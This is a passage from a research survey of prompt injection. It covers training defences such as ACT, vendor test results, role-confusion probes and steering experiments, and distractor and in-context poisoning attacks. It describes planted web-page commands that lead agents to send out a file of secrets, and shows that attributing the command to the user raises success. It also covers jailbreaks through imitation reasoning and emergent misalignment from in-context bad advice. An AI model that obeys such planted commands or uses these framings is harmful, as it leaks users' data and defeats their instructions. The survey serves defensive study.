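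Each training pair consists of a clean prompt, which contains a task and some data, and a "wrapped" prompt, which is the same prompt with an instruction planted in the data. A frozen copy of the original model processes the clean prompt, and the model being trained processes the wrapped one. Training makes the second model's activations near the end of the prompt closer to the first model's. Unlike activation patching, ACT trains the model to produce the clean activations itself.

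The loss is

L_ACT = average over pairs of Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖ h(wrapped)[ℓ, t] − h₀(clean)[ℓ, t] ‖²

where h[ℓ, t] is the vector at layer ℓ and token *t* in the model in training, and h₀ is the corresponding vector in the frozen copy. If the clean vector is (2, 0) and the wrapped one is (2, 1), that position adds 1 to the loss. If the wrapped one is (2, 3), it adds 9. The clean vectors never change, so the software computes them once and stores them, and the loss covers every layer.

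The planted text makes the two prompts different lengths, so the software has to match up their tokens. It converts both prompts to the full chat format, then works backwards from the last token of each for as long as the tokens match. This shared suffix is usually about six tokens long. It contains the markers that end the user's message and open the model's turn, plus the first tokens of the model's reasoning section. The markers come after all the text in the prompt, so the causal mask lets them attend to all of it, and the method works wherever the attacker's text is.

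Matching the vectors at six tokens can't guarantee a matching answer. The model computes the probabilities for its first word from the vector at the last of those tokens, so if the loss reached zero, those probabilities would be the same as the original model's on the clean prompt. But later words can still depend directly on the planted text, because the loss doesn't constrain the vectors of the planted tokens. ACT relies on a good start leading to a good answer, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

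A model could also learn to ignore planted instructions by becoming worse at following any instructions. To discourage this, Shah and colleagues add a second term:

L_total = L_ACT + λ × L_benign

L_benign is the same loss, but both models get the same harmless prompt. It grows whenever training changes the model's response to an ordinary request, and λ sets its weight. The training set had only 500 examples with planted text and 500 ordinary instructions.

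For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same models with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which uses the same prompt pairs but trains on the output. The model reads the wrapped prompt and learns to reproduce the reasoning and answer that the original model wrote for the clean prompt. For a reasoning model, that text can be thousands of tokens long per example.

They tested both methods on SEP, the set of giveaway-word items that Zverev and colleagues built, which neither method had used in training. They also measured accuracy on five classification tasks with no attack and on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Each cell lists the figures for the original model, ACT and BCT, in that order.

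| Model | Attack success on SEP | Accuracy on clean tasks | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 61.6%, 2.3%, 4.8% | 80.0%, 68.3%, 78.2% | 60.9%, 58.9%, 59.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9%, 2.7%, 4.0% | 81.2%, 80.4%, 78.2% | 80.3%, 76.8%, 78.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.6%, 3.5%, 7.1% | 90.3%, 89.3%, 89.1% | 69.6%, 67.8%, 68.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.2%, 21.7%, 14.7% | 88.8%, 72.1%, 86.0% | 83.1%, 74.9%, 72.4% |
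| Phi-4-reasoning | 96.5%, 31.7%, 45.2% | 69.6%, 66.8%, 6.7% | 75.9%, 73.3%, 58.1% |

Training on a thousand examples removed nearly all of the attacks' success on the first three models, without changing the architecture. Qwen3-8B and Gemma lost little ordinary ability, but GPT-OSS-20B lost 17 points on the clean tasks and 8 on the exam. Shah and colleagues' general claim that ACT does little harm to ordinary ability is therefore too generous for GPT-OSS-20B. BCT made Phi-4-reasoning almost useless on the clean tasks.

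ACT also did far better than SecAlign on Qwen3-8B, where attacks on SEP still succeeded 49.9 percent of the time with SecAlign. But Chen and colleagues designed SecAlign for models that don't write out their reasoning, and Shah and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as fair.

Shah and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each ACT model and gave it eight tries per example. The attackers succeeded on 37 to 63 percent of the examples for four models and on nearly all of them for Gemma. Attacks usually succeeded more often against BCT models. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate was 94 percent for BCT and 59 percent for ACT. The tests also covered only single exchanges, with the task in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. They leave agents, which read untrusted material in the middle of a long task, to future work.

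In a further experiment on jailbreaks, Shah and colleagues replaced a trained model's reasoning with reasoning in which the original model had decided to comply. Models trained with ACT still refused at least 98 percent of the time, while most of those trained with BCT followed the substituted reasoning. ACT therefore appears to determine whether a model will refuse before its reasoning begins.

The other experiment used steering, adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. Shah and colleagues took the average difference between the activations of the ACT model and the original. Adding enough of it to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse almost every jailbreak, and subtracting it from the ACT model undid most of the defence. The same happened on Qwen3-1.7B, but the other three models gave only partial results. So a simple shift in activations accounts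 for much of the defence on the Qwen models. This fits the view that a transformer already has what it needs and lacks only the right training. However, the right response to planted text is to carry on with the user's task, which is harder than refusing.

### Results for commercial models

OpenAI updated its test results for the GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, some of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses. GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, worked about 0.05 percent of the time. Indirect attacks worked 3.77 percent of the time on Sol, 3.32 percent on Terra and 2.94 percent on Luna.

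The direct and indirect tests used different attacks, so the gap can't be attributed to the source of the text alone. Still, we would expect such a gap if models learn a ranking more easily when the texts being ranked have clearly different roles. In an indirect attack, the planted instruction is inside material that the model needs for the task.

The percentages are averages over attempts in OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance of a breach in real use. Luna's 2.94 percent also depends on the attackers used, and the best of the attackers Shilov and colleagues trained did far better against the same model.

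The setting and the number of attempts can matter even more. VentureBeat compared results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model used a computer's graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

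If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, an attacker would reach 79 percent after eight tries. Reaching that rate actually took up to 200 tries, which suggests that some situations were easy to exploit while others withstood repeated attempts. The average for a single attempt is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any particular situation.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers. In agent tests without the safeguards Anthropic uses in production, however, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Evidently a model can stay as good at resisting injected instructions while getting worse at refusing malicious requests. OpenAI had a similar problem with refusals in November, when it had to adjust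 what its GPT-6.2 models refuse because they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Failures in simple conflicts

Models can fail to follow a ranking of instructions even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models conflicting instructions, one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. The models did not reliably follow the system prompt, even on simple matters of format. They also strongly preferred certain kinds of instruction, regardless of the source.

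Such a preference can make a ranking seem to work when it doesn't. Suppose a model writes in English 90 percent of the time when one instruction specifies English and another specifies French. If the system prompt specifies English and the user asks for French, the model appears to follow the system prompt 90 percent of the time. If the two languages are swapped, it follows the system prompt 10 percent of the time. The average is 50 percent, the same as for a model with no ranking, so a fair test has to include both arrangements.

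Defenders of training can point out that these models date from early 2025 or before, and that the tests included no attackers. Giving users the format they asked for does much less harm than sending their private data to a stranger. Inconsistent behaviour may also just mean that the models were poorly trained.

Geng and colleagues' results weaken that last reply. They tried fine-tuning, got only modest improvements, and concluded that models need deeper changes to their architecture. SecAlign and ACT achieved much larger gains, but with the simpler rule of ignoring any instruction in the data. Under a full ranking, a model must also choose between legitimate instructions that conflict, and success with the simpler rule doesn't show that it can learn to do this reliably.

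### Better at following anyone's instructions

Another objection is that training a model to follow instructions well may also make it better at following an attacker's. Yue and Yao suspected this when more capable models proved easier to attack in batches. A model that overlooks a condition buried in a long prompt will sometimes overlook a planted instruction too, and training it to notice such conditions could remove this accidental protection.

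Supporters of this view reply that following an instruction well and choosing which instruction to follow are different abilities, and that developers can train both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception to the pattern in the batch tests. Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 at coding and agent tasks and did no worse on prompt injection. These cases show that a developer can make a model more capable without making it easier to attack. They don't refute the objection, because extra training against attacks may have made up for a stronger tendency to comply.

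### Equal ranks and wrong labels

Some attacks would still work even if a model obeyed a ranking perfectly. The five strangers in a batch all have the rank of user, so the ranking gives the model no reason to prefer one of them. The planted sentence may not conflict with any other instruction, since the other four people never said they didn't want a link in their answers. The model needs a rule about scope, under which each person's instructions apply only to that person's question. Yue and Yao's defensive instruction stated such a rule, but not every model followed it.

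Training can also make a labelling mistake more harmful. *When Context Gets Root* points out that a model trained to trust privileged roles will give more influence to any text that carries a privileged tag. If software attaches the wrong tag, or an attacker imitates one, the training helps the attacker. Wang and colleagues found undocumented options that let a ChatGPT app give its message the priority of system text, and a model that followed the ranking perfectly would have obeyed any app that used them.

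## Third view: models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds

A ranking of sources only helps if the model can tell which source a piece of text came from. Role tags are meant to provide that information, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models mostly infer who is speaking from cues such as writing style. On this account, which the paper calls role confusion, a model gives a command on a web page a user's authority if it sounds like a user, even though it arrives under a tool tag. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), a plainer version of the same work, compares this to guessing a stranger's profession from clothes and speech instead of checking an ID card. The model's guess is usually right because tags and style usually agree, but an attacker writes text whose style doesn't match its tag.

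Ye, who comments on the forum LessWrong as charlescye, suspects that models learn much of this in pre-training, before developers teach them to follow instructions. Later training would then have to override an association that is already strong.

The account also suggests why training against attacks can seem more effective than it is. A model can resist a planted command because it recognises the text as tool output, which has no authority however it is worded, or because the command resembles a familiar attack. Ye and colleagues think current models mostly rely on recognising familiar attacks, which would explain why they score well on fixed tests but fail against attackers who keep rewording their commands. This pattern is only indirect evidence, since a model that perceived roles correctly most of the time would show it too. Telling the two explanations apart requires measuring the role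 the model assigns to a piece of text.

### How a role probe works

A probe trained on ordinary conversations wouldn't work here, because user text in them both has a user tag and sounds like a user. The probe could learn either cue, and researchers couldn't tell which.

Ye and colleagues therefore started with text that had no speaker, taken from large collections of web pages. For each model, they took 250 passages and made five copies of each, one each with the tags for system text, user text, the model's reasoning, its answer and tool output. The copies had identical words, but their positions could have differed, because an answer normally comes after a reasoning section and so appears later in the context. They put random filler of matching length in front of the other copies, so any consistent difference between the model's vectors for the copies must come from the tags.

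The probe reads the vector *h* at one token and gives each role *r* a score, using weights w_r and a constant b_r that it learns. A softmax, the same function that attention uses, turns the scores into probabilities:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

The probability for "user" is the token's Userness, and the probability for "tool" is its Toolness. If a token scored 3 for user, 1 for tool and 0 for each of the other three roles, its Userness would be about 78 percent and its Toolness about 11 percent. Training used only the tokens of the passages, not the tags.

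Style never varied with the tag in the probe's training data, so the probe could not have learned to associate questions with users. If it still gives a high Userness score to untagged text that sounds like a user, then the model must represent that text the way it represents user-tagged text, at least along the directions the probe reads. The model could still represent tags and style separately in other directions.

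### The same text under the wrong tag

Ye and colleagues first tested a short conversation with the open model gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average 85 percent probability of being reasoning. That average was 83 percent with every tag removed and 85 percent with the whole conversation inside user tags. Even inside user tags, the reasoning had a Userness of only 2 percent.

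They then took 200 conversations with real users and measured the users' words in four open models, first under user tags and then with the whole conversation inside tool tags.

| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Toolness under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
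| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness under tool tags stayed between 76 and 88 percent, whereas it would be close to zero if the tag determined which role the models assigned to the text. The pattern held through the layers of all four models. Tool tags had even less effect on the models' own answers, which still read as 85 to 98 percent assistant text.

These figures probably overstate the confusion in a real attack, because the tool tags enclosed a complete conversation, with questions and replies in their usual order, whereas a command planted on a web page is surrounded by an article. When Ye and colleagues measured planted commands in 100 attacks on an agent, average Userness was 51 percent and Toolness 33 percent. That Userness is still far too high for tool output, but the tag and the surrounding page evidently have some effect.

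Position is the misleading cue for system text. On gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the context had a Systemness of nearly 100 percent, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began at the 100th token had about 5 percent. This may help explain the failures that Geng and colleagues found when system prompts and users gave conflicting instructions. Ye and colleagues tried to predict whether the user's instruction would win in 160 such conflicts, using the ratio of Systemness to Userness. The AUROC was 0.74, which means the prediction had a 74 percent chance of ranking a random case in which the user won above a random case in which the user lost. Guessing would give 0.5, and predicting from the number of tokens alone gave 0.59.

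### One command in 212 settings

A misread role only matters for security if the model acts on it. To test whether it does, Ye and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page. The page contained a planted command to send a file of secrets to an outside server.

To vary the command's Userness, the researchers changed the text around it, using 212 templates. They kept the command's own words the same because new wording might avoid a pattern the model had learned to refuse. They also couldn't rewrite it in a more user-like style, because users have no single style. Of the templates, 73 stated in plain words who had written the command, 42 imitated the message formats of other models, 67 were small variations on such formats, and 30 gave no sign of a source. The researchers drew 1,000 random combinations of a template and one of ten Wikipedia articles, and measured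 Userness on the command's own tokens before the agent responded.

Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24 percent of the set but all of the top 5 percent by Userness. The agent sent the file in 2 percent of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 percent in the group with the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between.

Perhaps a claim to be the user is just a better attack, and Userness only records that the claim was there. Ye and colleagues checked this with a regression that included both:

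log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the template claims to be the user) − 0.64 (if it claims to be a tool)

With the claimed role held fixed, an increase of ten percentage points in Userness multiplies the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. The probe therefore measures something that the claimed role does not capture.

This fits Pandey and Bhujang's finding that a false claim to speak for the security team could mislead a model classifying log entries when blunt orders could not. Models also give more authority to text that imitates their own reasoning. Rephrasing such text without changing its argument cut its success rate from 61 to 10 percent. Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist such text, but apparently by learning to distrust their own reasoning. They also report that, even with no attacker involved, Claude models sometimes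 write text that sounds like a user's command and then treat it as a real one in later turns.

### A thermometer or a lever

Owain Mogford, who attacks AI systems professionally to find their weaknesses, repeated the main experiments on a single consumer graphics card and described the results in a blog post in June 2026. Using the same model, he found effects in the same direction, though not always of the same size. He objects that the probe's reading may predict compliance without causing it, because a change of style might raise the reading and separately make the model comply.

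He tried to settle the question with steering, which changes the model's activations without changing the text. He used 16 harmful questions, each with imitation reasoning in either its original or its rephrased form. Steering along the probe's "reasoning" direction changed the probe's reading a great deal but barely changed the model's behaviour. When he steered both forms to a reading of about 93 percent, attacks with the original wording succeeded 75 percent of the time and those with the rephrased wording succeeded 25 percent of the time.

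Mogford first took this to mean that the direction reflects the model's behaviour without affecting it, but he withdrew that conclusion after running a positive control. He built a new direction from the difference between attacks that had succeeded and attacks that the model had refused, which should change behaviour if any direction could. Pushing the rephrased attacks towards success lowered their success rate from 25 to 19 percent, and pushing the original attacks towards refusal lowered theirs only from 75 to 62 percent. His set-up might therefore have been unable to change the outcome with any direction.

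He also tried activation patching, replacing the vectors of the original wording with those of the rephrased version at three layers. Success fell from 75 to 25 percent, but a random change of the same size lowered it just as much, so he could not attribute the drop to role.

Mogford thinks two findings suggest that the probe's reading goes along with an attack's success but doesn't reflect its cause. About 95 percent of the difference between the two versions' vectors lay outside the directions that the probe uses for role, and among texts in the same style, the probe no longer predicted which attacks would work. Neither is strong evidence, because a small part of a vector can have a large effect, and with only 16 questions, each one changes the result by about six percentage points.

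### The reply from economics

In a reply to Mogford's post, Ye (as charlescye) agreed with much of this, but wrote that the probe's direction is a downstream measurement of perceived role and need not be the direction the model uses. The team's early steering results had looked good but turned out not to be robust. On this reading, the paper's claim is that role confusion causes obedience, and that could be true even if steering along the probe's direction does nothing.

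To support the claim without a working intervention, Ye used instrumental variables, a method from economics. Researchers who cannot control a suspected cause look for something that changes it and affects the outcome only through it. In the agent experiment, the template serves this purpose. The command stays the same, but changing the template changes both the command's Userness and its success. Success cannot have caused the Userness, because Userness was measured first. A hidden factor that explained both would have to vary with real role tags, respond to false claims about the source and influence whether the model complies. Ye argues that anything with all three properties is perceived role or a component of it.

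The argument is weakest in requiring that the template affect the outcome only through Userness. A false message header might also set the command apart from the article around it, or make it look like the start of a new task. The model could then comply for one of those reasons while Userness rose without causing the compliance, and no single hidden factor would need all three properties. Ye accepts that the case is even weaker for imitation reasoning, because rephrasing changes many things at once.

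### Steering a command from "tool" towards "user"

In July 2026 another group tried steering gpt-oss-20b again, with a direction that did not come from a probe. They prepared two versions of a web page with the same planted command. In one, the text just before the command attributed it to the user, and in the other, to a tool. They recorded the model's vectors at the command's tokens in layer 11, averaged them for each version and took the difference:

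v = average(user version) − average(tool version)

They then added this vector to the command's tokens in the tool version, scaled to the length of the model's own vector *h* and multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Even with α below one half, a role probe three layers later gave the command a Userness of nearly 100 percent. This result mainly checks the method, since the vector came from a difference in claimed role. The main finding was that the share of runs in which the agent sent out the secret file rose from near 0 to nearly 80 percent as α increased, with 50 trials at each setting. Subtracting the vector in the user version reduced success to almost zero. Adding a random vector, with 20 trials at each setting, did not produce a comparable rise.

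With 50 trials, a rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is small compared with a rise of nearly 80 points. The text also stayed the same as α changed, so more persuasive wording can't explain the rise. For this model and this kind of cue, the internal change that a false claim produces is enough to make the agent obey. Mogford's thermometer analogy therefore seems wrong for false claims about who wrote a command.

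This view may still be right about style. The group derived the vector from explicit claims and did not try to steer text towards the "reasoning" role, where style is the main cue. Nobody has shown that a user-like tone without an explicit claim acts through the same direction.

The vector may also encode more than the command's apparent author, because it includes everything that differs between the two versions at those tokens. For instance, the model might represent a command attributed to the user as a job to do and one attributed to a tool as material to report. Comparison with a random vector shows that the effect is not just damage to the activations, but it can't distinguish the effect of apparent authorship from the effect of treating the command as a job.

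### Where the effect does not carry over

In *CounterSteer*, a paper on a steering-based defence, Mark Russinovich (2026) tested the role direction on two models. On gpt-oss-20b, the results supported Ye and colleagues. Steering along the role direction changed how often attacks succeeded, and successful attacks had higher Userness than blocked ones at all 12 layers he checked. In 96 percent of samples, though, the probe scored the planted text as more like tool output than the legitimate record beside it. A planted command can apparently succeed without passing for user text, as long as it looks more like user text than the commands that fail.

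On Qwen3-30B, steering along the role direction at a comparable strength did not change attack success, and Userness did not predict it. Steering along a different direction, which Russinovich had derived from the contrast between attacks the model followed and attacks it resisted, did change attack success. Ye and colleagues found that user-style text kept its Userness inside tool tags in four models, including a Qwen3-30B model, but Russinovich found no sign that this misreading decided what the model did. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) also found that role probes were only moderately good signals of attack, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.82 on newer Qwen and Gemma models.

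*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) complicates the claim that models go by sound. It found that Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B tracked a sentence's role when the user's request made it clear, even though the sentence was worded the same each time. The experiment used pairs of user messages containing the same sentence, such as a request for a sum. In one message, the user asked the model to carry out the sentence. In the other, the user asked for a summary of a note that contained it. Half the messages had quotation marks around the sentence. In the strictest test, quotation marks went with one role in training and with the other in testing. A probe on the model's vectors still distinguished instructions from data with an AUROC of about 0.92 on both models. A classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51.

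Yu and colleagues then tested whether this role direction affects behaviour. They took 100 pairs of requests, one for the weather and one for a calculation, and let the model choose between two tools. In the calculation run, they replaced only the part of the vector that lies along the role direction with the corresponding part from the weather run. If *d* is that direction, with length 1, and h_D is the vector from the weather run, the patched vector is

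h′ = h + ((h_D − h) · d) d

Replacing only the part along this one direction switched the model's choice of tool in 82 to 98 percent of pairs in layers 18 to 22 of Qwen-2.5-7B. Replacing everything except that part switched it in only 4 to 7 percent. Mogford's first clue looks weaker as a result, because one direction out of thousands accounted for nearly all of the effect here. In layers 8 to 16, the same patch never switched the choice, although a probe can already read the role there. An intervention can therefore fail because it is at the wrong depth, even when the information is present.

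The result is odd because both requests in each pair were genuine user instructions, so their roles were the same and only the required tools differed. If changing the role direction switches the tool, then that direction must also carry information about what the model is about to do. The vector from July could have the same defect. Still, when Yu and colleagues used the role direction to push activations back towards their usual range at layer 24, attack success in a controlled test fell from 46 to 26 percent, and accuracy on ordinary tasks did not change.

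### Attacks that need no confusion

Where role confusion occurs, it is a reason to mark text in a way that no wording can imitate, as ASIDE does with its rotation. But even identifying every role correctly would not stop all attacks. The five strangers in a batch are all users, so the model also needs a rule about whose answer each instruction applies to.

Correctly identifying the role a text comes from also doesn't help against a hotel review that praises Hotel D without giving an order or pretending to come from the user. The assistant can recognise the review as outside material and still recommend Hotel D because of it, since taking reviews into account is part of its job.

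## Fourth view: any added text shifts an answer, whether or not it gives orders

On the fourth view, all text in the context shifts the model's answer to some degree. A review that changes a recommendation only by praising a hotel is the normal case, and a planted command is just text that shifts the answer a lot.

A model's design supports this view, because no step checks whether a sentence is a command. A command, a joke and a worked example all affect the answer through the same attention heads. Developers reward models for following instructions, so commands have an unusually large effect, but on this view they differ from other text only in the size of that effect.

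An odds ratio puts these effects on one scale. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If P₀ is the probability of the outcome with neutral filler and P₁ its probability with the planted text, then

odds ratio = [P₁ / (1 − P₁)] / [P₀ / (1 − P₀)]

An odds ratio of 1 means the text made no difference. In the invented hotel example, the planted review raised recommendations of Hotel D from 24 to 81 percent, an odds ratio of about 13.

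Text that gives no orders can still change an answer by distracting the model from the question, making answers related to the text more likely, or supplying examples whose pattern the model continues.

### Distraction

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for irrelevant sentences that would make a model answer any math problem incorrectly. Their method, CatAttack, uses GPT-4o to add text to a problem, a cheaper model called DeepSeek V3 to attempt it, and a third model to check the answer. The cycle repeats up to 20 times. CatAttack made DeepSeek V3 fail on 574 of 1,618 problems that it had previously solved. Of those altered problems, 114 also made DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, fail.

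When people checked the altered problems that R1 had answered incorrectly, only 60 percent still had the same meaning as the originals. Rajeev and colleagues then chose three additions that could go with any problem: advice about saving money, a remark about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a number as the answer. When they tried these on 225 problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5 to 4.5 percent, and the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose from 2.8 to 8.0 percent.

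This evidence is weaker than it looks. The higher figures count a failure if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. If a model makes random errors in 1.5 percent of runs, at least one of three independent runs will go wrong 4.4 percent of the time. With an error rate of 2.8 percent, that rises to about 8 percent. Errors tend to cluster on hard problems, so chance may explain less than this, but it is fairer to look at each addition separately. On R1, the savings advice multiplied the error rate by 1.7 and the suggested number by 2.0. According to the abstract, the cat remark more than doubled errors, but the detailed results list no increase on R1 and a factor of 1.24 on the smaller model.

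The additions also made some answers much longer. With them, 16 percent of R1's answers and 10 percent of those from OpenAI's o1 were more than twice their original length. Answers to the same problem vary in length, so some of this may be chance too.

Other tests have found larger effects, usually with distractors that resemble the question. According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), Mirzadeh and colleagues found that one irrelevant clause could lower accuracy on school mathematics problems by up to 65 percent. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that distractors lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 14 to 20 percentage points for reasoning models and by as much as 41 for some ordinary models. The most disruptive distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the subject of the problem.

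Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added three kinds of text to 11 tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9 percent with random documents, 20 percent with unrelated chats and 38 percent with text written to resemble the question. This average is a harmonic mean, which a few low scores can pull down sharply. On competition mathematics alone, the score fell from 87.7 percent to between 81 and 84 percent, whichever kind of text was added. With distractors present, accuracy declined as the models reasoned for longer.

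Gemini 2.5 Pro is now old, and newer models seem harder to distract. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues rewrote competition problems in 13 reversible ways, three of which interleaved a second problem with the first. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3 percent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8 percent. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52 percent, but mainly because it refused to attempt many of the problems. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), adding unnecessary steps to a chain of reasoning changed the accuracy of GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash by at most one point. Neither study used the CatAttack sentences, so this is only indirect evidence that those sentences would now fail.

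Open models still have trouble with unrelated text. Golikov and colleagues also put several separate problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Accuracy fell for all five open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In the models they examined internally, the middle and late layers gave 10 to 16.5 percent of their attention to the earlier problems and solutions while solving the last one. This attention share alone doesn't prove that the earlier material caused the errors.

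### Association

Added text can also favour a particular wrong answer by association, beyond the general rise in errors from distraction. Jiang and colleagues found that sentences mentioning a false answer can make a small model give that answer, even when they truthfully say it is false. A related word can be enough, such as "France" when the false answer is "French", so the model isn't simply copying. Mentioning the right answer can likewise improve recall.

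Their one-layer transformer shows how this can happen by counting alone. Every word has a set of yes-or-no features, and the words that tend to appear around an answer share most of its features. Attention is equal for all words, so in the simplest version a candidate answer's score is

score = (context words that differ from the candidate in exactly one feature) / (all context words)

Suppose there are three features, so the words run from 000 to 111. If the context is 001, 010, 100, then 000 scores 3/3 and no other word scores above 2/3, so the model answers 000. Now an attacker adds 110, 101, 011 and 110 again. The score of 000 falls to 3/7, and 111 scores highest with 4/7. The model now answers 111, even though that word never appeared in the context and the context contained no orders.

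The weakness is harder to exploit when attention separates relevant words from irrelevant ones. When Jiang and colleagues generated training data in which only one cluster of words was informative, the transformer learned to attend mostly to that cluster. An attacker would then need associations close to the subject of the question, such as a review that keeps linking Hotel D with the station and a good night's sleep. However, the real language models in these experiments are too old to show how often this works on current ones.

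### Learning from examples

A language model can pick up a rule from examples in its context without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers trained only for this task. They received pairs of inputs and outputs generated by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the output for a new input. An attacker could change some of the pairs.

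For a simplified one-layer transformer without the softmax, Anwar and colleagues proved that replacing a single pair can force any prediction the attacker chooses. Earlier work had shown that this model does the equivalent of one step of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model to fit data. With a single number as input and a suitable step size, its prediction for a new input *x* from *M* examples is roughly

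prediction = *x* × (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_M y_M) / *M*

Suppose the rule is y = 2x, the examples are (1, 2), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the new input is 3. Each product xy is 2, so the prediction is 3 × 8/4 = 6, which is correct. An attacker who wants 9 needs the products to add up to 12. The three untouched examples contribute 6, so the attacker replaces the fourth with (1, 6). To get 300 instead, the attacker uses (1, 394). The model has no step that would discard 394 as an outlier.

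Transformers with the standard GPT-2 design were also vulnerable, but attacks designed for the simplified model did not work on them. Training these transformers on prompts with altered examples made them much more robust, even when the attacker changed more examples than had been altered in training.

This result shows that planted text can force a precise outcome without giving an order. But the attacker has to know the question and the other examples to calculate the false pair, and the attacks on the GPT-2 models also required access to their weights. Someone who plants a hotel review usually doesn't know the traveller's exact question or the rest of the context.

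### Bad advice as an example to follow

Examples can also affect how a language model behaves on subjects they don't cover. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow examples of bad behaviour make a model behave badly in general. They first found it after fine-tuning, and Afonin and colleagues later produced it with examples in the context alone.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether the harmful text itself is responsible. They put sets of eight pieces of dangerous advice, about either money or extreme sports, into the context in two ways. One presented the advice as an assistant's answers to earlier questions, for the model to continue, and the other presented the same words as documents to consult. They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro 64 questions, most of them on other subjects, and had another model judge the answers.

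The financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers by 30.0 percentage points more when it appeared as demonstrations than when it appeared as documents. For the sports advice, the difference was 31.6 points. With documents, the rate stayed below 1 percent. The gap was almost as large on the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk or similar dangers.

The result depended mainly on whether the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue. When Liu and colleagues explicitly asked the model to continue in the same style, the rate for documents rose from 0 to 68 percent. They also tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and other models, and several of them showed no gap between demonstrations and documents.

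These results count against the simplest form of the fourth view, in which any harmful text in the context shifts the answer. Eight pieces of dangerous advice had almost no effect on Gemini's answers to unrelated questions when nothing in the context suggested that the advice was an example to follow.

### Contamination between honest users

One person's text can also make another person's answer wrong when neither is an attacker. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied agents that serve a team and reuse what they learn from one member to help another. Suppose a hospital employee asks how many patients came in "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent stores the exchange. A colleague who means the calendar year then asks the same question and gets the count for the past 12 months.

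Yang and colleagues call this unintentional cross-user contamination and divide it into three types:

- In semantic contamination, the agent reuses one person's meaning of a term, as with "last year".
- In transformation contamination, it reuses a way of processing results, such as rounding costs to the nearest whole number.
- In procedural contamination, it reuses a way of working, such as counting each patient once when the later user wants every visit.

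The researchers tested GPT-4o, now an old model, in two kinds of system. One wrote code to query two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, and kept past questions and solutions in a shared memory. The other worked in a simulated Slack workspace, where every user's conversation remained in the context. The researchers wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for the person who introduced them, and paired each with up to three later tasks that the agent could do correctly without the convention. They ran each pair three times.

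They also tested a defence in which a language model rewrites each exchange to remove personal preferences and local conventions before the system stores it. Each cell gives the contamination rate before and after this rewriting.

| Data | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59%, 28% | 69%, 47% | 44%, 41% | 60%, 41% |
| eICU | 89%, 63% | 67%, 7% | 64%, 50% | 71%, 33% |
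| Slack | 83%, 0% | 20%, 7% | 67%, 7% | 57%, 6% |

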